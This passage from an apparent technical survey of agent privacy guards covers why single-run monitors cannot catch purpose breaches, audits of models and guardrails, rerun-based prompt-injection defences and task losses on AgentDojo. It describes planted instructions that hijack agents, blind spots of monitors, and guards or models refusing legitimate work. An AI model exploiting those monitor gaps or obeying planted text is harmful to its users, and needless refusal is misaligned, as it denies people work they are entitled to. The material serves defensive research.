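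None of the 2026 systems described here decides whether a particular person may know an inferred fact, though some come close. *Dynamic Authorization for Knowledge-Base Agents in 6G* (2026) controls which kinds of relation an agent may query in a telecommunications knowledge base. Its "InferenceCheck" step tests whether the agent's profile entitles it to query that relation, not what the answers imply together. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) trains a language model to consider the user's permissions and the knowledge that a query implies before it answers. This is closer to authorising knowledge, but the permissions are still labels on information, and the system relies on the same model that might disclose a secret to withhold it. The proposal in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* goes furthest, because it would require approval of each inferred claim for each recipient and purpose.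 The study behind it, of how users react to inferences about themselves, is evidence that people want this kind of control but does not show that software can enforce it.

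## What cannot be detected by watching a single run

A check just before disclosure can compare the agent's message with a record of everything the recipient has already received. It would still miss some breaches, because they depend on what the agent would have done if a secret had been different, and no record of a run contains that. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that looks at one run at a time cannot catch these breaches unless it also flags some runs that comply.

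### The same free hours, a different offer

Their example is the scheduling assistant that may disclose whether its user is free but not why she is busy. Suppose a colleague asks to meet her on Tuesday morning, and consider two calendars she might have:

| | Calendar A | Calendar B |
|---|---|---|
| Nine o'clock | Busy: team meeting | Busy: confidential job interview |
| Ten and eleven o'clock | Free | Free |
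| Assistant offers | Ten | Eleven |

Either offer is acceptable by itself, since the hour is free and the message gives no reason. But both calendars have the same free hours, so unless the assistant chooses at random, only the hidden reason can explain why the offers differ. The assistant may be leaving a gap in case the interview runs late. A system that tracks copied text would miss this influence, as it would miss the request for the supplier's price list.

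Pandey and colleagues reproduced this in LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents. Their guard checked tool permissions, purpose labels, the origin of the data and the user's consent, and it allowed every step in both runs. They point out that the difference between the runs could come from a harmless way of breaking ties, a deliberate choice or a planted instruction, and that the guard cannot distinguish between these causes.

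### Properties of runs and properties of systems

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) provides the terms for this problem. A trace property is a test that each run passes or fails by itself. It is a safety property if every failure includes a bad event that an observer can recognise in finite time and that nothing later can undo. "The system may not write to the network after reading from a file" is a safety property, because once a run has written to the network after reading a file, nothing it does later can make it pass. So is a limit on the total number of calendar slots an agent may share.

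A hyperproperty is a test of the whole set of runs that a system could produce. For example, a company might promise that its mean response time over all runs is under a second. A slow run doesn't break the promise if enough others are fast, so the run can't be judged alone. Noninterference is a hyperproperty about secrets. In the form that matters here, any two runs with the same public inputs must look the same to an outsider, even if their secret inputs differ. Detecting a violation therefore requires comparing two runs. Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty 2-safety if two runs are always enough to prove a violation.

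Some hyperproperties are easier to monitor because the relevant runs all take place. Clarkson and Schneider describe a secret split into shares, and a system that must not output all of them across its runs. A monitor that kept a record of past runs could enforce this. Tom's questions about the meeting room and the badges are similar, since he asks both and the system can record both answers. But the scheduling assistant's user has only one calendar on Tuesday, so a log cannot include the run with the other calendar.

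### The purpose condition and the proof

Strict noninterference would forbid the assistant to reveal anything about the calendar, which would make it useless. Pandey and colleagues therefore use a weaker condition. In slightly simplified notation, for every two runs t and u that the agent could produce:

```
if     low(t)    = low(u)
and    D(hi(t))  = D(hi(u))
then   α(obs(t)) = α(obs(u))
```

Here low(t) is the declared purpose and other non-sensitive inputs, hi(t) is the sensitive context the agent can read, and obs(t) is what it discloses. The function D keeps only the sensitive context that the agent is entitled to use for that purpose, in this case which hours are free. The function α keeps the features of the disclosure that the policy covers, such as the hours offered and any reason given. If the information the agent is entitled to use is the same in two runs, those features of its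 disclosures must also be the same. The two calendars above violate this condition because D gives the same result for both but the offers differ.

The main result then takes four steps:

1. Take any run t, and imagine an agent that could produce only that run.
2. The only pair to compare is t with itself. Its disclosure equals itself, so this agent satisfies the condition.
3. A monitor that sees only t cannot rule out that it is watching this compliant agent. If it must never raise a false alarm, it may not flag t.
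4. The same is true of every run, so the monitor flags none and detects no violation.

The proof does not depend on how intelligent the monitor is, so using a better language model as the monitor would not help. The proof is short because it follows almost directly from the definition, and Pandey and colleagues do not claim that its ingredients are new. Their contribution is to show that an ordinary rule about an agent's purpose has this form.

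### Nine models as judges

Pandey and colleagues also gave the violating pairs to nine language models. They used ten scenarios, which varied the hours, the hidden reason and the wording, and repeated each one three times. They first had the model judge the steps one at a time, and counted the trial as blocked if the model refused any step. They then showed the model both runs together.

| Model | Violating pair, one step at a time | Harmless pair, one step at a time | Violating pair, both runs together |
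|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3, Qwen3.7-max, Qwen3-30B | 0 of 30 each | 0 of 30 each | 30 of 30 each |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 3 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

Chance could easily account for the difference between three blocks and one, so Kimi's three blocks are not evidence that it detected the leak. All nine models blocked every trial in which a planted instruction told the agent to forward information to an outsider, so they were not simply permissive either.

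The first column is as expected from the theorem, because no step contains anything wrong. The last column shows that most models can recognise the violation once they see both runs, though Llama did so in only 17 of 30 trials. The evidence would be stronger if the models had also judged harmless pairs, because a model that flagged every pair would also have scored 30. Pandey and colleagues report no such test. The repetitions add little, because the models ran at a setting that makes their answers nearly repeatable, so each figure is closer to ten independent tests than to thirty.

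### An audit of Claude Sonnet 4.6

The theorem doesn't establish whether real agents make such choices. To find out, Pandey and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a scheduling agent and varied only the hidden reason, keeping the free hours fixed. They chose the design in advance, alternated between the two conditions, and required the agent to share times often enough that it could not appear discreet by refusing. They found no leaks in 80 trials, which is compatible with a true leak rate of up to 3.7%.

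In their first analysis, they found a statistically significant difference between the conditions that persisted when they changed the random seeds. When they read the raw outputs, they saw that the agent had offered the same hours in both conditions and that their software had been counting a word whose phrasing happened to differ. They withdrew the finding because their policy covers the hours, reasons, level of detail and recipient, but not the choice of words. Ignoring word choice is reasonable for a calendar, but if an agent's phrasing reliably changed with the secret, a recipient who noticed could learn something from it. The agent therefore passes the audit only under this particular α.

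### Six guardrails ranked by design

Pandey and colleagues also ranked six existing guardrails by how many of eight kinds of composition failure each could detect. The eight include actions outside the user's task, data from a forbidden source, disclosures that together reveal too much, and purpose breaches that are visible only across several runs.

| Guardrail | What it observes | Kinds covered, of 8 |
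|---|---|---|
| Human approval of each call | The current action | 0 |
| Task Shield | Whether the action serves the user's task | 1 |
| RTBAS | Labels and dependencies | 3 |
| CaMeL | Data flow, control flow and permissions | 5 |
| Fides | Confidentiality and trust labels | 7 |
| SAFEFLOW | Labels and the origin of data | 7 |

All six designs miss the purpose breach that is visible only when runs are compared. That result is secure because none of the six compares runs, so the theorem applies to them all. The other scores are less secure, because Pandey and colleagues based them on the published designs and ran none of the software. They tried to be generous, and credit Fides with catching disclosures that add up to too much, although under its basic rule a hundred yes-or-no answers carry the same label as one. But they give human approval no credit even for catching actions outside the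 task, though the person approving usually knows what she asked for. A score of "seven of eight" is therefore an estimate of what a design could do, not a measured detection rate.

### What a recipient learns from the offer

What a colleague can learn from an offer of eleven o'clock depends on how likely the assistant was to make that offer in each case. Suppose he starts with a 10% suspicion that the nine o'clock appointment is a job interview. Bayes' rule gives:

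| Assistant's habit | Offers eleven if it is an interview | Offers eleven if it is not | Colleague's probability of an interview after the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reason | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Leans towards a gap | 80% | 50% | 15% |
| Always leaves a gap | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The message is the same in every row, so we cannot tell whether it would take the recipient above a knowledge policy's limit without specifying how the agent would have behaved if the secret had been different. Halpern and O'Neill's definition of knowledge already requires this specification, because it covers every history of the system consistent with what the recipient has seen.

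Database auditors can meet this requirement because a database follows a known rule, so they can calculate the total it would report for any set of salaries. Nobody has written down the rule by which a language model turns a calendar into an offer. If the colleague does not know the rule either, he learns less, but he could work out the assistant's habits by arranging meetings with it every week or by using the same product himself.

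The dismissal could leak in this way too. Suppose Tom asks which three of the four people in finance could staff a trade fair next spring. The agent has worked out that one of them is leaving, and omits her. If Tom knows that the agent always omits a departing employee and otherwise omits somebody at random, his probability that she is the one being dismissed rises from 1/16 to 1/4. If she is also missing when he asks about another fair, it rises to 4/7, above the owners' limit of 1/3. A second model that read Tom's record would find two lists of available colleagues, and it could not detect the leak without also knowing how the agent chooses them.

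### Is it fair to demand no false alarms?

The theorem covers only monitors that never raise a false alarm, and few security tools meet that standard. The standard is so strict that a monitor applying only the purpose condition couldn't flag even the message "She can't do nine because she has a job interview", because an agent that wrote this sentence regardless of what the calendar contained would comply with the condition. Pandey and colleagues avoid this odd result by putting purpose breaches that labels reveal in a separate category, which a monitor can catch from a single run.

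At the other extreme, the strictest form of label tracking would miss nothing but leave the assistant unable to schedule anything. An operator needs to know how much more could be detected by accepting a moderate number of false alarms.

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, gives a limit. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the leaking runs that a monitor blocks and the clean runs that it allows. Guessing scores 50%. For a monitor that sees one run,

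```
best balanced accuracy = 1/2 + TV/2
```

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how differently clean and leaking agents behave in what the monitor can see. It is 0 if their outputs have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. Suppose a clean assistant offers ten and eleven equally often, while a leaking one offers eleven in 80% of runs. TV is then 0.3, so the best possible score is 65%. A monitor reaches it by blocking every offer of eleven, which stops 80% of the leaking runs and half of the clean ones.

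Now suppose that interviews and team meetings are equally common, and the leaking assistant always offers eleven with an interview and ten with a team meeting. It offers each hour half the time, just as the clean assistant does. For a monitor that sees only the offers, TV is 0, and any rule that blocks 30% of the leaking runs also blocks 30% of the clean ones, so accepting false alarms gains nothing. A monitor that could also read the calendar, and knew which pattern to look for, would do better. Blocking every run in which the offer fits the pattern would stop all the leaking runs and half of the clean ones, for a score of 75%.

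Requiring no false alarms therefore understates what monitors can detect when a leak changes the overall pattern of offers, or when the monitor knows the secret and the habit, but it makes no difference when the leak is invisible in a single run. Language models may also fall well short of the limit. In Xu's tests, an assistant serving several customers sometimes disclosed a detail belonging to the wrong one. Even when the detail was clearly the wrong type, such as a blood group given as a delivery address, nine models averaged 60.9%, while a 20-line program scored 100%.

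### Running the agent again

The theorem does not apply to a monitor that compares runs. Xu found that models asked to imagine the second run scored 50.4%, no better than guessing. The value they imagined for the customer's detail matched the real one 1.2% of the time. When the models received an actual second run, with the other customer's data changed, and a rule for comparing the two, they averaged 90.0%.

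Some agent defences outside the ranked six already compare runs or predict what would happen in another run, though they detect planted instructions rather than leaked secrets. *MELON* (2025) runs the agent again with the user's task replaced by a neutral one. If the agent still makes a similar tool call, the call probably came from text in a tool's result and not from the user. *AgentSentry* (2026) replays a step under up to four conditions, with and without the user's request and with the tool's result cleaned or unchanged. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) replaces one source with neutral text and asks a judge model whether the agent would still make the call.

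To protect the interview, an operator would change the secret instead. It would replace the interview with a team meeting at the same hours, disable the tool that sends messages, and see what the assistant offers in a second run. The replacement has to be thorough, because if the mailbox still contains an email confirming the interview, the secret is still present in the second run.

Most agents also behave partly at random, so two runs may differ even if the secret had no influence. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (Tschantz, Datta and colleagues, 2014) studies this problem for websites that choose advertisements using visitors' data. It proves that an outsider can never be certain that a secret influenced the output, because a system that ignored its inputs might have produced the same outputs. But it also proves that interference is equivalent to a causal effect, so an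 outsider can test for it as a medical researcher tests for the effect of a drug. An auditor would assign the hidden reason at random over many runs, then calculate how often a difference as large as the observed one would arise if the reason had no effect.

An auditor needs many more runs to detect a smaller effect. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in how often the agent offers eleven o'clock requires nearly 400 runs in each condition. The same chance of detecting a rise to 55% requires nearly 1,600. The 80 trials with Claude could therefore have missed a slight tendency to favour one hour.

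The auditor must also decide what to compare. In Xu's tests, models that compared only the requested detail caught 99.7% of leaks in that detail but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. Models that compared everything caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere, but also flagged 75.7% of clean replies, mostly because of harmless changes in wording.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proposes a way to avoid writing D for every task. It compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent that follows the same plan but never obeys planted instructions, and counts as a leak only what the reference agent would not have revealed under any input. Suppose an assistant may send its user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. If an attacker's email tricks it into sending the calendar, that is not a leak, because the attacker could have got the calendar by requesting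 a meeting. If the email also makes it send a password reset code, that is a leak, because the reference agent would never have sent the code.

This method works for attacks, but it would accept the scheduling assistant's offer of eleven, because the assistant needed no planted instruction to make it. It also requires the plan to be fixed before the agent reads untrusted text. Dongol excludes agents whose model chooses every call, because there is no reference agent to compare them with.

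### Writing from permitted data alone

The theorem limits detection but does not rule out prevention. An operator could remove the assistant's discretion by requiring it to offer the earliest free hour. A monitor could then check each offer against the free hours and flag any wrong one from a single run, without false alarms.

If the assistant needs some discretion, it can write to the colleague without having seen the reasons. Pandey and colleagues compare this with secure multi-execution, which runs a program once for each level of secrecy. *Transparent IFC Enforcement* (2020) defines the technique so that each run receives only the inputs its level may see and produces only that level's output. One run of the assistant would see only the free and busy hours and write to the colleague, and another would see the whole calendar and write to the user. The interview can't influence the message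 to the colleague, just as it couldn't if the calendar tool returned only free and busy hours.

According to *Multi-Execution Lattices Fast and Slow* (2021), an ordinary program that already obeyed noninterference behaves as before under this arrangement. If an agent behaves partly at random, however, its two runs may disagree. The public run could offer a meeting at eleven while the private run tells the user to expect one at ten. The private run can avoid this by reading the message that the public run sent, since information may flow from public to private.

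The colleague's message also no longer benefits from the hidden reason, so the assistant can't leave a gap after the interview, even if the user would want one. She can restore the gap by marking ten o'clock as busy, which puts it in the data that the first run may use.

Multi-execution would not protect the name in the dismissal example, for the same reason that labels don't. Every employee may read both documents, so the run that writes to Tom would receive both and could still work out who is leaving. The purpose condition would also hold, unless whoever wrote D had ruled out the combination.

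## Costs in completed tasks and in delay

Running an agent once for each level of secrecy would keep the interview out of the colleague's message, but the operator would have to pay for every extra run. Even a simpler check may refuse a call that a legitimate task needs, and the user has to wait while it runs. Papers on many of the defences described so far report the resulting loss in completed tasks on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark for agents that use tools.

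### What AgentDojo measures

AgentDojo gives an agent simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tools, and a set of tasks to do with them. For the attacked cases, the testers plant an instruction in something the agent will read. The user might ask the agent to pay a bill, for example, while a line in a transaction record tells it to send money to a stranger. The software then checks separately whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted. This gives three figures:

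- Benign utility is the share of tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it.
- Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- The attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which it carries out the attacker's goal.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on a benchmark version with 97 tasks and 949 attacked cases, so each task accounts for about one percentage point of benign utility.

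An agent can get a low attack success rate by doing very little. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports no successful attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 under its default instructions, but the model often put off financial actions the user had not fully specified. The researchers therefore told the model that it had enough information to act and should not ask for clarification.

The standard attacks are also fixed, while a real attacker can adapt to the defence. *AutoDojo* (2026) generates attacks that adapt. On DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a text filter called PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, but adaptive attacks still succeeded in 8.2% of cases. The filter also cut benign utility from 89.5% to 54.4%, a large loss given that fixed attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time without the filter.

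AgentDojo tests whether outsiders can hijack an agent, not whether the agent reveals a protected conclusion. If an honest agent's answer about badges told Tom who was being dismissed, such a test would record a completed task, because no attacker had achieved a goal. AgentDojo's figures therefore show how much legitimate work is lost when planted instructions are stopped. The loss from protecting a conclusion could be quite different, although some of the most protective settings in TOP-Bench and the tests with several agents also lost legitimate work.

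### Tasks lost to the guard

All the results below are from 2026. In each cell, the first figure is for the model without a guard and the second is for the same model with one.

| Model | Guard | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-max | CaMeL | 66.3% → 43.1% | 55.2% → 45.2% | 21.2% → 0% |
| Qwen3-max | ToolFence | 66.3% → 64.3% | 55.2% → 62.1% | 21.2% → 0% |
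| Llama3.3-70B | CaMeL | 59.8% → 37.1% | 47.7% → 39.3% | 15.5% → 0% |
| Llama3.3-70B | ToolFence | 59.8% → 57.5% | 47.7% → 55.2% | 15.5% → 0% |
| GPT-4o | AgentCap | 81.4% → 78.4% | 73.6% → 74.9% | 45.6% → 5.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | AgentCap | 7.2 points lower | 75.7% → 75.0% | 33.2% → 0% |

Rows for different models can't show which guard is better. The models differ in how many tasks they can do and how easily an attacker can mislead them, and the two research teams used different sets of attacks.

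The first four rows come from *ToolFence*, so CaMeL's figures are from a competitor's rerun, not from its designers. *ToolFence* used the same model for both of CaMeL's roles and counted execution errors as failed tasks. CaMeL needs a model that can write a correct program for each request, so some of its loss may reflect how well these two models program. The comparison does not include Fides or RTBAS.

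With AgentCap, GPT-4o completed three fewer of the 97 tasks and GPT-5.4 completed seven fewer. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran each test once, so chance could explain a difference of three tasks. They wrote the policies by hand and froze them before the tests, but they worked from the benchmark's own task descriptions, and a company seldom knows so exactly what its staff will ask for.

Under Progent, the model generates the policy at runtime. With GPT-4o, the agent completed 68.0% of tasks under Progent, about ten percentage points fewer than under AgentCap. The generated policies often allowed only the arguments the model had predicted, so they blocked legitimate calls. The gap gives a rough idea of how much hand-written policies improve task completion, though the two systems also differ in other ways.

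A guard can also increase the number of completed tasks when attacks are common, because a hijacked agent often fails to do what the user asked. With Qwen3-max, ToolFence lowered task completion by 2.0 points without an attack and raised it by 6.9 points under attack. The gain in completed tasks would offset the loss if about 22% of tasks were attacked. Most organisations probably face far fewer attacks, so the column without attacks is a better guide to the everyday effect.

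The loss in completed tasks depends heavily on the work. In *AIRGuard*, Qin, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tested a guard that checks whether the user's task justifies each action and looks for risky sequences, such as reading a secret and then sending data out. They used two other benchmarks, each with 50 legitimate tasks. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the share completed fell from 88% to 84% on AgentTrap, which tests add-on instructions and scripts for agents. On DTAP-150, which covers files, code, finance, law and telecoms, it fell from 94% to 76%, while successful attacks fell from 18% to 6%. A judge model flagged clear overreaction, such as refusing a legitimate request, in nine of the 50 legitimate DTAP-150 tasks. The number of completed tasks also fell by nine.

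Before a run, ToolFence has a model turn the user's request into a list of permissions. If a call falls outside the list, a second model reviews whether the task needs it. In another test, the researchers switched off this review with Llama3.3-70B on ASB, a benchmark that also includes attacks through the agent's memory. Completion under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the 40.1% without any guard. The attack success rate hardly changed, falling from 5.1% to 4.8%. Letting a model add missing permissions therefore recovered tasks in this test with little loss of security.

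### How long the checks take

Suppose a purchasing assistant makes 30 tool calls in a run, 27 to read information and 3 to send messages. If a rule check takes 5 milliseconds, running it on every call adds 0.15 seconds. If a check by a second model takes 2 seconds, running it on every call adds a minute, and running it only on the messages adds 6 seconds. An operator could run the rule check on every call and the model check only on the messages, which would add 6.15 seconds.

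Measured times can replace these assumptions:

| Check | Time per call | All 30 calls | Three outgoing calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifying an AIP token | 0.049 ms | 0.0015 s | 0.00015 s |
| Issuing and verifying an AgentCap token | 0.15 ms | 0.004 s | 0.0004 s |
| Uchibeke's rule check, hosted | 53 ms | 1.6 s | 0.16 s |
| Uchibeke's rule check, local | 174 ms | 5.2 s | 0.5 s |
| One call to Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0 to 1.7 s | 31 to 52 s | 3.1 to 5.2 s |

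The first row comes from *AIP* (2026), which describes a signed token that records who delegated a task and what the agent may do. The 0.049 milliseconds is only the time a Rust program took to verify a simple token. Including the token in a real web request on the same machine added 0.22 milliseconds, or less than a hundredth of a second over 30 calls.

Such a check is fast partly because it doesn't use the agent's history. An AIP token can include a spending limit, but the verifier doesn't add up what the agent has already spent. AgentCap does check the session's history to see whether a new permission would complete a forbidden combination, and this took only 0.6 microseconds. It compares short lists of permissions and doesn't interpret text.

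Uchibeke's hosted check is slower because it looks up the agent's passport, signs the decision and handles a web request. Evaluating the policy takes about 15 of the 53 milliseconds, a total that excludes the request's travel time to and from the service. The local version is slower still because it starts a separate Python process for each decision. Even so, Uchibeke puts a typical tool call at 200 milliseconds to several seconds, so most users would not notice the delay from either version.

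The Gemini row is only a stand-in for a second-model check, because *AIP* timed ordinary agent work. Each of its ten runs had one call that delegated a task and another that carried it out. A smaller screening model could be faster. Uchibeke lists 50 to 200 milliseconds for one but does not describe a measurement. A model that had to read everything a recipient had ever received would probably be slower.

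*ToolFence* measured how much model checks slow down whole tasks. With Llama3.3-70B on ASB, a model that judged every call made 2.8 judgements per task and raised the running time to 3.6 times that of the unguarded agent. On average, each judgement added nearly as much time as the whole unguarded task took, although extra steps after a refusal may explain some of the increase. The complete ToolFence system made 0.9 judgements per task and took 1.8 times as long as the unguarded agent. With no judgements during the run, it still took 1.5 times as long, probably because a model has to write the permissions before the agent starts. A longer run would spread that initial delay over more calls, so an operator can't apply these multiples directly to a run of 30 calls.

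The best available figure for the delay from label tracking is again a competitor's measurement of CaMeL. On 200 AgentDojo cases with Qwen3-max, the average time was 6.3 seconds without a guard, 10.3 with ToolFence and 81.7 with CaMeL. *ToolFence* attributes CaMeL's delay to repeated model calls as it writes and runs its programs. Combining two lists of permitted readers should take almost no time, so a label system that needed fewer model calls could be much faster.

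Extra tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for, are harder to compare. ToolFence's token use stayed close to that of the unguarded agent, but the count covers only the main agent, not the models that write and review the permissions, whose tokens the operator also pays for.

### Checking only outgoing calls

Checking three calls instead of 30 avoids most of the delay but may miss a violation. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, prove when checking only some calls is safe. They assume a checker that never makes a mistake and can always stop the action it examines. This checker keeps a run within the rules if and only if every possible first violation happens at an action it checks, because nothing later can make the run compliant once a violation has happened.

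If a policy limits only what recipients may learn, the first breach is always a disclosure. A perfect checker could therefore skip the purchasing assistant's 27 reads, provided the system still recorded what they returned. But queries to outside services also disclose information. If ten of the 27 reads were such queries, 13 calls would need checking, and the 2-second model check would add 26 seconds instead of 6.

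Checking only outgoing calls is not enough if the policy also restricts what the agent may read or the order of its steps. For example, an agent forbidden to open both the calendar entry and the badge list in one run could open both before writing its message. A late refusal also wastes work, because the agent may have to start again without the source it should not have used.

Kang and colleagues compared two systems on simulated customer service, using GPT-5.4. PolicyGuard, an existing guard, checks calls that would change a customer's account. PolicyGuide, their own system, tracks the whole procedure and tells the agent before each reply which step is still missing. On tasks for a telecoms company, the agent succeeded in all four attempts at 19.3% of tasks with no guard, 20.2% with PolicyGuard and 61.4% with PolicyGuide. On a smaller set of telecoms tasks, the agent both succeeded and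 followed the required steps in 17.5% of attempts with no guard, 13.1% with PolicyGuard and 56.2% with PolicyGuide.

A guard that explains what is missing can help an agent finish, so guards don't always reduce the number of completed tasks. The gain was large for telecoms, where the rules prescribe long sequences of diagnosis and repair. In retail, the share of tasks completed in all four attempts rose only from 59.6% to 61.4%, which could be chance. PolicyGuide costs about $0.40 per conversation in model fees. It is also mainly advisory. An agent can get an intercepted call through by immediately repeating it, so PolicyGuide would not stop a determined attacker by itself.

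### Costs that the benchmarks miss

A benchmark score does not include the hours spent writing the policy behind it. AgentCap's banking policy covers 11 permissions and forbids nine of the 55 possible pairs. Even at this size, rules can conflict. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's analyser showed that no agent could get permission to delete a customer under their customer-service policy, because one rule required an earlier permission that another ruled out. They had to correct a similar fault in the banking policy.

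The policy then has to keep up with changes in the organisation. Tallam describes how people change teams, records of who may see what go out of date, and staff reconfigure agents without reviewing their permissions. A policy that was right in March may by June refuse a new employee or still admit one who has moved to another department, and benchmarks with fixed policies can't measure these errors.

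Keeping a history across runs and agents also takes work and can delay actions. The text takes up little space, but someone has to protect it, decide how long to keep it, and make sure all the agents use the same version. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a system called Bounded Agents, which uses a session's history to reject forbidden combinations of actions. Its guarantee assumes that the system decides on actions one at a time. If ten agents shared one record and each submitted a message for a 2-second check at the same moment, the last would wait 20 seconds for its result. If the checks ran in parallel instead, two agents could each send half of a secret before either disclosure appeared in the record.

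Approval requests take up people's time and can also make human approval a weaker safeguard. *ToolFence*, citing Anthropic's account of its coding agent, says that users accept the vast majority of permission requests and that this can weaken their scrutiny. This effect is known as approval fatigue. A high acceptance rate is only indirect evidence of it, because most requests may deserve approval. A better test would include some requests that users should refuse, and measure whether users catch fewer of these as approval requests become more frequent.

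Tallam cites one delegation protocol that let 79.5% of actions proceed automatically, sent 6.1% to a person and blocked 14.4%. At those rates, in a run of 30 calls, a person would have to answer about two requests, and the system would block about four calls. Two requests per run are manageable if the agent runs once a day, but not if it runs every ten minutes. Waiting for an answer can also delay a run far more than any software check, since a person in a meeting may take an hour to reply.

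Systems can make fewer requests by remembering earlier answers. Janus, which *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* also covers, applies the user's standing rules first and passes only the remaining calls to an assistant that can consult her. Reusing answers works well for actions such as opening a particular folder. It is riskier for disclosures, because an approval to send Tom the badge list, for instance, should lapse once he has seen the calendar entry.

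Finally, a guard may block the synthesis that the agent was deployed to produce. In one AgentTrap case, an agent tries to read eight procurement documents of doubtful reliability and produce an authoritative ranking of suppliers, which the benchmark classifies as disinformation. AIRGuard blocked one of the eight reads, and the agent gave no ranking, which counts as a successful defence. But a purchasing manager who wanted to compare suppliers would need much the same reads and the same kind of answer. A completion rate also gives every task equal weight, so it could be high even if the agent handled all the routine requests and refused the few comparisons that justified its cost.

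### Three settings

How much these costs matter depends on who receives the agent's answers and how much harm a wrong disclosure would do.

| Setting | Suitable checks | Likely main cost | Evidence for that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal assistant | Rules on every call; a second model on messages to other people | Interruptions | Delays measured, partly with stand-ins; approval fatigue mostly conjecture |
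| Shared workplace assistant | The same, plus a record of what each recipient has received | Upkeep, and refusals as the record grows | Conjecture |
| Medical or personnel records | Narrow tools, a second model on every disclosure, approval by someone entitled to the information | Refused or late answers that people needed | Conjecture |

A personal assistant needs an inference check mainly when it writes to someone other than its user. Checking three such messages would add a few seconds, which hardly matters if the user isn't waiting for them. AgentDojo's banking, travel and office tasks are closer to this setting than to the other two settings, so its completion figures are most useful here.

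A shared assistant has to take account of what each reader has already received, so it would probably refuse more often over time. Almost any answer would be safe in the first week, but after a year of questions about rooms, badges and schedules, some readers might need only one more harmless fact to reach a protected conclusion. AgentDojo scores each task separately, so it can't measure this increase.

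A mistaken disclosure of medical or personnel records can do lasting harm, so a minute's delay is acceptable for most reports, though it may not be in an emergency. A mistaken refusal can also do harm, for instance by keeping a dangerous drug interaction from a doctor. None of the tasks in AgentDojo, DTAP-150 or the customer-service tests is set in a hospital or a personnel department, so there is little basis for estimating how often a guard would make either mistake there. A hospital could find out by first running the guard alongside its existing controls, recording its refusals without enforcing them, and having doctors review the list.
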